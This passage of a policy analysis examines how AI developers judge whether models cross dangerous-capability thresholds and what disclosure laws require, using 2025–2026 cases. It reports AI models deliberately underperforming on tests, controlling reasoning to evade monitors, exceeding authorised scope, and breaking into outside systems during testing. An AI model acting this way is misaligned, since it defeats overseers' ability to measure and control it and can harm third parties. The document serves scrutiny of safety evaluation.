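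Updates also make it hard to reconstruct what an older model could do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card warns that its figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models, so they may differ from the figures OpenAI published at launch. The newer figures help a customer choose between today's models, but they don't help someone check whether an old classification was right.

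Counting compute involves similar choices. Suppose Heron's successful training run used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a failed stretch that Alder had to restart used 0.8 × 10^25, and producing artificial training data took another 0.5 × 10^25. Alder could report 9 × 10^25 or 1.03 × 10^26, and only the second figure is above the states' threshold of 10^26. Lawmakers can limit this choice by listing what to include, as the state laws do for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Such a list is harder to write for capability tests, because the best ways to draw out a model's abilities keep changing.

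### When is the evidence enough for a rule-out?

A low score doesn't rule out a dangerous capability unless several assumptions hold. Barnett and Thiergart list three for existing models:

- The testers have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task can't do the real task by some other route.
- The testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

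Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is a person misusing the model, because testers can try to think of everything an attacker would. They see no way yet to justify the assumptions for a model acting on its own, which might find a route that no human noticed.

A model may also underperform because it recognises a test, even though its developer did not choose this. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites this behaviour as a growing problem.

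Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. Publishing the assumptions would take little effort and would let outsiders find the weak points. The halt is much harder to accept. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so the rule could stop most frontier development whether or not a model was dangerous.

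Testers often reach a conclusion by combining weak evidence. METR judged that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, even though METR had no reliable time horizon for Sol. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but someone who distrusts OpenAI's scores has less reason to accept it.

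### Do companies' reports support their claims?

The best-known criticism of companies' claims to have ruled out dangerous capabilities came in June 2025 from Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published strong results and then called their models safe without explaining why.

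In biology, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four tests, and the fourth was becoming too easy to be useful. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of its High threshold but did not explain why they were still below it. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison, which Reed and colleagues later added. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

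Stein-Perlman found similar gaps in cybersecurity. OpenAI said its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, but one of its systems, Deep Research, had solved 70% of them. Anthropic reported, without giving a figure, that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than an earlier model on three simulated networks. The earlier model had already passed two of the three.

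He also accused the companies of weak elicitation:

- On a set of AI-research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 from Sonnet 3.6. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.
- Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only AI-research test. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.
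- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%.

Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model wasn't dangerous, so Meta reached the right conclusion from a bad test. He also says he cherry-picked his elicitation examples, because the companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that the gap between reported and real capabilities can be huge, but they can't support his broader claim that reported capabilities are substantially weaker overall. His complaint about missing explanations is stronger, because anyone can check it by reading the reports.

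No comment under the post is identifiable as a company's reply. One commenter defended Anthropic's high thresholds by arguing that current tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a high score may be a poor measure of real-world usefulness. If that is right, a high score is weak evidence of danger, but the company then needs some other evidence that its model is safe, which is what Stein-Perlman was asking for.

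Reed and colleagues compared three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025 with a published checklist. They gave the companies a more formal chance to object by sending the assessments to their safety teams before finalising them. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, but none fully described how the testers had elicited the results, and none specified what findings would have disproved its conclusions about capability.

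### Did the reports improve in 2026?

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities, and were relying on safeguards to make them safe, as Stein-Perlman noted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. A company that says its model might have these capabilities no longer has to prove that the model lacks them. His criticism was therefore somewhat weaker for the strongest models, although the companies had not explained their earlier rule-outs.

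Some reporting was better in 2026. Google has published a separate document on its testing methods with each major release since Gemini 2.5, according to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*. The same essay says that many of OpenAI's results still lack the number of trials or a description of how the company ran the test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues examine the April 2026 release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which they regard as an example of the most cooperative disclosure. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies published evaluations. But key parts of the risk assessment remained redacted, the capability tests relied substantially on Anthropic's internal methods, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the results that mattered for safety. This is one case in a paper arguing for stricter standards, not a survey of the year's system cards.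 Still, if a release this cooperative had these gaps, the 2026 cards probably addressed the 2025 criticism only partly.

Some information is withheld for good reason. Publishing a set of bioweapons questions could help an attacker, or spoil the test if the questions ended up in another model's training data. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example question, with dangerous details removed if necessary. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let confidential reviewers see the rest. If that is impossible, they would not let a scientific paper use the result to claim that a model is below a threshold.

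| Judgement | What a reader can check | What a reader usually can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | Which tests the system card lists, and whether earlier cards listed others | Tests the developer ran and left out |
| Elicitation | Whether the card states the tools, the number of attempts and any refusal training | Whether more effort would have raised the score |
| Timing and version | Whether the card identifies the version that took the test | How much the model changed between the test and release |
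| Scoring | Whether the card explains the scoring rule | Transcripts that would reveal cheating or faults in the test |
| Compute | Whether the developer says what its total includes | The training records behind the total |
| Rule-out | Whether the developer says what result would have changed its mind | Secret test questions and redacted evidence |

Anyone with access to the released model can rerun a public test, and ARC Prize publishes its testing software. Readers can do much less to check a secret test on a version that only the developer has. An outside evaluator's name on the report isn't enough to show that the result is reliable, either. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. METR was unusually open about this in its report on Sol. It said that OpenAI had to approve the text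 and could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, but that METR had not changed any conclusion as a result of OpenAI's review.

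## What have developers done when their models neared a threshold?

Four times between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic or OpenAI announced that a new model had crossed, or might have crossed, a safety threshold for the first time at that company. These announcements are some evidence that developers don't usually benefit from hiding such results. That evidence is weaker because each company had most of the required safeguards ready by the time it classified the model, which made its obligations easier to meet, and because in three of the four cases the company said only that it couldn't rule out a crossing.

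### Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards. A model reaches the relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the proxy tasks for this ability, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some of the outside experts who probed Opus 4 told Anthropic that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 was above the threshold, and said that this is slower to determine as models get closer to a threshold.

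Alder faced a similar choice in the earlier example, where installing the safeguards was cheaper than finding out whether Heron needed them. Anthropic called its decision precautionary, but its policy also required the stricter safeguards for any model it couldn't place well below the threshold. The requirement didn't apply to Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under the older ASL-2 standard because its improvements on the weapons tests were more modest.

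The main new safeguard for users was a set of filters that monitor conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and because the weights are a large file, a limit on outgoing data would slow a theft and give security staff time to notice it.

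Anthropic described the extra computing the filters required as "moderate" and warned that they would sometimes block harmless questions. It had started preparing the safeguards after launching Sonnet 3.7, before it knew whether the next model would need them, so it didn't have months of work left when it classified Opus 4. It also reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Being able to correct a mistaken classification makes it easier for a company to be cautious.

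The outside experts' impressions support Anthropic's decision, but Anthropic relayed them to the public. The experts also described only how the model behaved and did not judge whether it had crossed the threshold.

### ChatGPT agent as High in biology

Two months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step research. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that it was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

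OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports scores barely different from those of o3, which OpenAI had placed just below its High threshold in April. On a virology test, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score of 40%. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it did best of the models OpenAI compared but still scored below the median expert's 42%. A developer could have used these results to argue credibly that the model was below High.

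OpenAI gave more weight to what ChatGPT agent could do with its tools. Outside testers at SecureBio chose ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. In an exercise on obtaining a pathogen, the agent also got past an error that usually stopped earlier models, but it only partly completed the exercise.

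OpenAI also argued that recent improvements, though each looked minor, could together take a model past the threshold. This addresses the problem of Heron's monthly updates in the previous section, where no single update looked large enough to matter.

Some of the evidence weighed against a High classification. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that seldom refused requests. They thought an inexperienced user would still need practical laboratory skills, and that the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The model also scored below o3 in part of SecureBio's testing, apparently because the product changed during the tests and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. OpenAI published these results but still classified the model as High.

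OpenAI then had to protect the model against theft and misuse. It installed a two-stage monitor, in which a fast filter picks out conversations about the dangerous subject and a slower model judges whether an answer is safe to show. OpenAI says it had announced its preparations in June, so this was another classification that came after much of the work. The classification also brought the company some good publicity. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High without definitive evidence and presented this as a practice for others to follow.

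### GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, and treated it as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports three main tests:

- In professional-level hacking competitions, the model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On a test of whether a model can consistently find and exploit flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, up from 87%.
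- It completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, where its predecessor had completed 8.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's indicative thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI considers this necessary but not sufficient for a High classification, because the simulated networks have no active defenders and the other tests cover only isolated skills. It therefore said it couldn't rule out High.

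OpenAI kept GPT-5.2-Codex below its High threshold because the model wasn't consistent enough. If the web-application test decided this, the margin between 87% and 90% was only about three successful attempts out of 102, since OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times.

In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, the model succeeded in 86% of simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for its predecessor. But it did slightly worse at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it solved none of the more realistic multi-stage scenarios.

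The safeguards were more of a burden here than in biology, because programmers are the model's main customers and many of them do legitimate security work. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitor caught 89% of the answers it was meant to catch, but only 24% of the answers it flagged should have been flagged. People who often use the riskier capabilities have to verify their identity to keep access to them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also held back full access through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their own products and run it at scale. Paying ChatGPT users got the model immediately, so OpenAI postponed only part of its revenue.

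### The complaint that OpenAI broke SB 53

Under OpenAI's framework, a High classification in cybersecurity also calls for safeguards against misalignment when the company uses the model widely internally. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. If the group is right, OpenAI broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the case as a possible first test of the law.

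OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". In its view, the framework requires these safeguards only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI's tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and it had noted this in the system card.

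The critics disputed both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since the model's less advanced predecessor had already led global rankings for completing tasks independently.

The system card partly supports the critics on autonomy. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, and it described the model's results on the network attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". It also admitted that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only afterwards, would not adequately protect against the risks of internal deployment. None of this proves that the safeguards were required, because a model can be more autonomous than the last one and still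 be unable to sabotage its developer.

OpenAI's strongest defense is that it published its interpretation on the day of the release. But it chose the narrower reading of its rule just when the broader one would have applied. It could have clarified the framework beforehand, as SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the claim remains an allegation.

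The dispute also shows a drawback of classifying cautiously. If OpenAI had judged GPT-5.3-Codex to be just below High, its framework would not have called for the misalignment safeguards, and the Midas Project could not have complained that they were missing. Critics would have had to prove that the model was above the threshold, which is much harder from outside. If regulators and watchdogs examine only the models that developers admit are dangerous, confidently ruling out a dangerous capability becomes legally safer for a company than classifying cautiously.

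### GPT-6 Astra, from August 7 to September 3

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before from several days of tests. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. According to Constantin, OpenAI has monitored all of Astra's tool use since that day, which adds about 20% to computing costs.

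OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, including some of Astra's. OpenAI attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part, rather than to the classification.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

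Of the four classifications, this is the only one for which the company offered direct evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, though the evidence came from OpenAI's own investigation. In August, OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing, but it cited no outside confirmation when it announced the classification. It did say it was reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers, who can at least tell whether the flaws are real.

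OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI only partly halted Astra's development, delaying some of it and continuing smaller-scale work under tighter controls. On August 28, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, so by the time the classification was official, OpenAI considered the condition for ending the halt met.

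This order is sensible because the company started protecting the model while still unsure how to classify it. But it means nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company would have announced a Critical classification on September 1 if the safeguards had needed another three months.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning, but at first only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber capabilities. Other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it wanted in the long run, and warned that the safeguards might pause or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring all of the released model's tool use has a "significant compute cost".

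The same document discloses that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, an unwelcome finding that OpenAI could have played down. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in a test without being caught. OpenAI stresses that this happened mostly under instruction, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But a low score from a model with this ability is weaker evidence for a rule-out. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had already found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on purpose on biology or chemistry questions, even when nobody had given it a reason to.

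OpenAI had both commercial and ethical reasons to be open about Astra. Announcing that the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems also advertised it to everyone who defends such systems. After the Hugging Face attack, outsiders were already asking what OpenAI's models could do, which made concealment riskier.

### Anthropic's findings on chemical and biological weapons

In 2026, Anthropic judged that its strongest models had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which covers help with new ones.

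Anthropic launched two related models on June 9. Faegre Drinker, a law firm, reports that Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, while Claude Fable 5 was for broader use and had added biological and cyber safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in their system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but it judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

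The finding on CB-1 required little of Anthropic, which had been running filters against biological weapons since Opus 4. Finding that a model had crossed CB-2 would have been more awkward, because Anthropic would have had to explain any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. The judgement that the model had not crossed CB-2 could still be correct, since one would expect models to reach the harder threshold later.

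Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold on May 26, two weeks before the launch, to "better track the threat model of concern". The revision may well have improved the definition, but its timing makes the judgement harder to assess. Readers need the result under both the old and the new wording to know whether the change affected the outcome.

Soon after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to powerful cyber models in an episode in which the US government cited national security, according to Faegre Drinker. No safety framework had prescribed this consequence of the launch, so a company deciding whether to publicise a capability has to consider how governments may react as well as the duties in its own policy.

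### Has Claude doubled the pace of AI research?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic judged that its models were below the AI research threshold because it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Some readers see no conflict here, since the share of research that Claude leads is a different quantity from the pace of progress, while others suspect that Anthropic has chosen a convenient threshold.

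Arithmetic supports the first reading. Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours, and Claude does 26 hours' worth of the work. Even if Claude did its part instantly, people would still need 74 hours, so the project would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to do half of the work. This follows from Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't become faster limit the speed of the whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where the main constraint became the time people needed to review code as Claude produced more of it.

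Even if Claude does a large share of the work, it may have little effect on progress. Claude might be running experiments that no one would otherwise have bothered with, or its experiments might have to wait for computing power.

But the pace could still have at least doubled, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. If Claude did its 26 hours of a 100-hour project instantly and cut the other 74 by a third, the project would take about 49 hours, slightly less than half the original time. A 26% share is therefore compatible with a pace above or below the threshold.

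The second reading starts from Anthropic's definition of the threshold as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic measures that progress by what AI systems can do, not by researchers' productivity. Suppose Claude had doubled what each researcher achieves, but a shortage of computing power had limited the rise in the overall pace of progress to 40%. Anthropic would then be above the threshold under the reading it rejected but below it under the one it chose.

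Pace is also hard to check because no one can observe how fast the field would have advanced without AI's help, only estimate it. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its older research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from within AI companies. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

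A sustained change also takes time to confirm. If the pace of progress doubled on January 1 and a company waited six months to be sure, it would declare the threshold crossed only after as much progress as the old pace would have produced in a year.

In its defence, Anthropic says it clarified the wording because readers had noticed the ambiguity. It also had little to gain from avoiding the threshold, since it had to produce risk reports on its most capable models either way. And in November, as described earlier, it told US regulators that it had met the threshold.

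That last step is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic wanted to stay below the threshold no matter what. It less clearly shows that the threshold works as a safety rule, because Anthropic based the finding partly on what it expected from future models, and investors also like to hear about fast progress. The charge of convenience is therefore a weak claim about Anthropic's motives but a strong criticism of the threshold, since Anthropic defines what is measured, holds most of the evidence and decides when it is sufficient.

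### The cases side by side

| Case | Finding the company disclosed | Main evidence | What followed | Cost | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Couldn't rule out the weapons threshold | Better results than Sonnet 3.7 on stand-in tasks | ASL-3 filters and security | "Moderate" extra computing; false alarms | Experts' impressions, relayed by Anthropic |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High in biology, without definitive evidence | New research abilities; a series of small improvements | Monitoring and security | Running the monitor | SecureBio found some new abilities |
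| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Couldn't rule out High in cybersecurity | Passed all three indicative thresholds | Monitoring and identity checks; misalignment safeguards in dispute | Later API access; false alarms; the SB 53 complaint | Irregular's results were mixed |
| Anthropic's strongest models, 2026 | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not | Anthropic's own assessment | Biological safeguards on Fable 5; Mythos 5 for vetted partners only | Fewer customers for Mythos 5 | Unclear |
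| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Unknown flaws found and used in working attacks | Tighter security, monitoring, limits on cyber access | Delays; "significant" computing cost; interrupted work | Software maintainers can check the new flaws |
| AI research at Anthropic, 2026 | Models below the threshold; company above it from November | Share of work led by Claude; estimated pace of progress | Risk reports | Little beyond the reporting | METR's review, based partly on redacted material |

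The cases fit a modest version of the incentive argument. Developers disclosed that a model had crossed a threshold when they could meet the resulting duties within weeks and still sell the model. No such finding prevented a model's release, so these cases don't show what a company would do if an honest classification meant giving up a product for a year. Some of the judgements that a model was below a threshold concerned thresholds that would have caused the developer more difficulty if crossed, such as CB-2. Companies that bias their judgements would produce this pattern, but so would honest companies that prepare in good time and whose models reach the easier thresholds first.

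### Crossings that nobody disclosed

The table can't include crossings that developers kept secret or never measured. The public would have seen the same announcements whether developers had disclosed every crossing since 2025 or hidden a dozen others. The cases therefore show that developers sometimes disclose crossings, but not what share they disclose.

The table also covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both published detailed frameworks and built much of their reputation on following them. It omits Google DeepMind and xAI, which had also said by August 2025 that their strongest models might have dangerous biology capabilities. Developers that don't test for dangerous capabilities, or don't publish their tests, have no classification to include.

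The public learned about at least one dangerous ability because of an attack. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI had underestimated what they could do. There is no sign that it was hiding a test result. Less visible mistakes may have gone unnoticed. Finding them would require testing the models that developers place below a threshold, as well as those whose developers have published nothing.

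## Do the duties reach models that are never released?

Some duties do, but most public disclosures are due only when a developer releases a model. In California, a large developer that keeps a model inside the company still has to follow its safety framework, report critical incidents and tell the state about risks from internal use, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report.

A model can harm outsiders without being on sale. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents, including one in May 2026 in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test. Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa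 applications to the US State Department during testing in summer 2026.

### What Alder gains and loses by keeping Heron inside

Suppose Alder would have to spend $50 million on safeguards if it released Heron, and Heron would bring in $30 million a month for six months before a better model replaced it. If Alder keeps Heron internal, it saves $50 million but loses $180 million in sales, so it releases the model.

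But Alder could also use Heron to help build a weaker model that stays below the threshold. If the weaker model brings in $22 million a month, Alder loses only $48 million in sales by keeping Heron internal, slightly less than the safeguards would cost. Its customers would then get the weaker model while its researchers use Heron.

A developer can gain a lot from using a model internally. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Alder could use Heron for research even if it also sold it, but keeping it internal denies competitors the same help. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose posts Willison (2026) quotes, accused Anthropic of widening a power imbalance by using its top model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the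 same. He argues that a company that wants to slow such research should stop its own staff from using its best model, though he doesn't want to slow it himself.

A developer that delays a release for long usually loses ground to competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that holding back Mythos from February to June probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A duty that begins at release is therefore more likely to prolong internal use by a few months than to keep a model off the market for good. But if the model speeds up AI research, its use may matter most during those months.

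### What the laws require before release

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party. A large developer's framework must also cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company and the risks of that use, including the risk that the model gets around oversight.

The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and gives the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. New York's RAISE Act will require developers to send similar summaries to the office that administers the Act.

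If Alder used Heron internally for nine months before releasing it, California might receive three summaries while the public received none. The summaries would also be only as informative as the assessments, which Alder designs itself.

The duty to report critical safety incidents also covers unreleased models, but the definition of such an incident is narrow. Google said that Gemini guessed a password in one of its three intrusions and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Intrusions like these, in which nobody is hurt, probably aren't reportable unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

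The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a provider places on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before then. A provider that plans to sell a large model must notify the Commission early, but under the Code of Practice it can wait until release to send its full safety report.

It is less clear whether the duties apply to a model that the provider never sells. Under one of the Act's recitals, they should not apply if the provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If Alder used Heron to write most of the code for the model it sells in Europe, the Commission could argue that Heron was essential to that product. Alder could reply that its customers never use Heron and that its engineers could have written the code more slowly without it.

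### What company policies add

Company policies restrict internal use more than the laws do, but they mostly govern the company's conduct rather than its public disclosures. For example, OpenAI's misalignment safeguards for internal use and its halt at the Critical threshold apply whether or not it releases the model. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework extends its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its more advanced capability levels for AI research.

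Anthropic has at least once delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Its Risk Reports are due on schedule even if it releases no models, so they are the main exception to the pattern of public reporting at release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, relaying the story, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to KTVU, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

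The public therefore learned roughly what was wrong with the model from a newspaper, and then from OpenAI's comments. These accounts don't include what a system card would normally contain, such as how often the model exceeded its instructions or how it scored on tests of dangerous capabilities.

No AI law required OpenAI to tell the public even this much. Without a release, it didn't have to publish a transparency report under SB 53, and the RAISE Act was not yet in force. If OpenAI was using the model internally, it had to give California a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks. A developer must publish its risk assessment if it releases a flawed model, but not if it cancels the release because it finds the flaw too serious. Cancelling is safer, but it leaves other developers and the public with less to learn from.

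Securities law can fill part of this gap, because a company that offers shares to the public must tell investors about material risks. Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus on October 26 that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month, according to Tech Trenches. Amodei announced the delay to the wider public five weeks later. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

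### The model behind 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. OpenAI had used the same model for the progress it claimed in September on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

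In this case, the public learned about an unreleased model because its developer chose to publish. No AI law required the developer to do so, since mathematical skill isn't a catastrophic risk under the state laws and the model had no release date.

The manuscripts are better evidence than most capability claims, because a mathematician can check a proof without access to the model. But they don't show how well the model can write malware or run AI experiments, and a count of successes doesn't show how many problems the model failed to solve.

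OpenAI received the benefit of announcing a capability (B in the fourth section's formula) without the part of K that begins at release. A company can attract investors and researchers this way while keeping its tests for dangerous capabilities private. A regulator might reasonably want to see those tests, since a model that can produce new mathematics may also be good at AI research.

### A proposal to disclose how AI builds AI

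*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a detailed blueprint published in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, defines "deployment" to include internal use. In October 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a plan from the group in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

The blueprint covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Every quarter, they would file a confidential report with the federal government on how far they have automated their AI research and how humans oversee it, using figures that an auditor can check. They would have to report any material change within four business days. The government would publish only an annual report that combines the companies' figures.

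Compute and spending would trigger these duties, so a developer couldn't avoid them by testing less or cancelling a release. Suppose AI systems did 10% of a developer's research in January and 40% in March. The developer would have to tell the government about the increase within days, even if nobody had checked whether the model behind it had a dangerous capability.

It would be hard to decide what the figures should be. In June, commenting on an earlier federal proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that metrics for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, do not yet exist. Anthropic's 26% figure, for example, doesn't show how much faster its research goes. But a regulator could start with simpler facts, such as which unreleased models a company's researchers use and what those models may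 do without human approval.

The federal government has not adopted the proposal. A White House task force is considering mandatory reporting by AI developers and has until early February 2027 to make recommendations, but its priority is incident reporting, according to MeriTalk. If a rule covered only incidents, developers would have to tell the government about a model that had attacked someone, but not about one that had doubled the speed of their research.

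Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October that would let the government, with a judge's approval, block the release or use of a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes letting officials halt internal use immediately for up to 72 hours, after which they would have to ask a court for an extension. Either power would help little if officials didn't know the model existed.

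### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On November 30, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced a trial rule that applies to models before release. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The rule is meant to give researchers time to examine a model before Anthropic uses it to build its successor.

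Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Reuters took Anthropic's shorter wait as a sign of commercial pressure, though Amodei said the company might lengthen it. If a company finishes a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would take up about 12% of the time between models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up half to three-quarters. Research would slow by less than these proportions, because researchers could still use the previous model.

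Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capability research and exempt safety work. The two can be hard to separate. If Claude builds a tool that finds faults in training data, the tool could make the next model both safer and more capable.

The rule also depends on a judgement about capability, since it applies only to models that advance the frontier. A company that wanted to skip the wait could decide that its new model was only as good as the last one. Developers probably have little to gain from avoiding a two-week wait, but a mandatory 90-day wait would give them a stronger reason to underestimate their models. A law could avoid this by applying the wait to every model above a set amount of compute, though that would also delay some models that don't advance the frontier.

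### The case against wider disclosure

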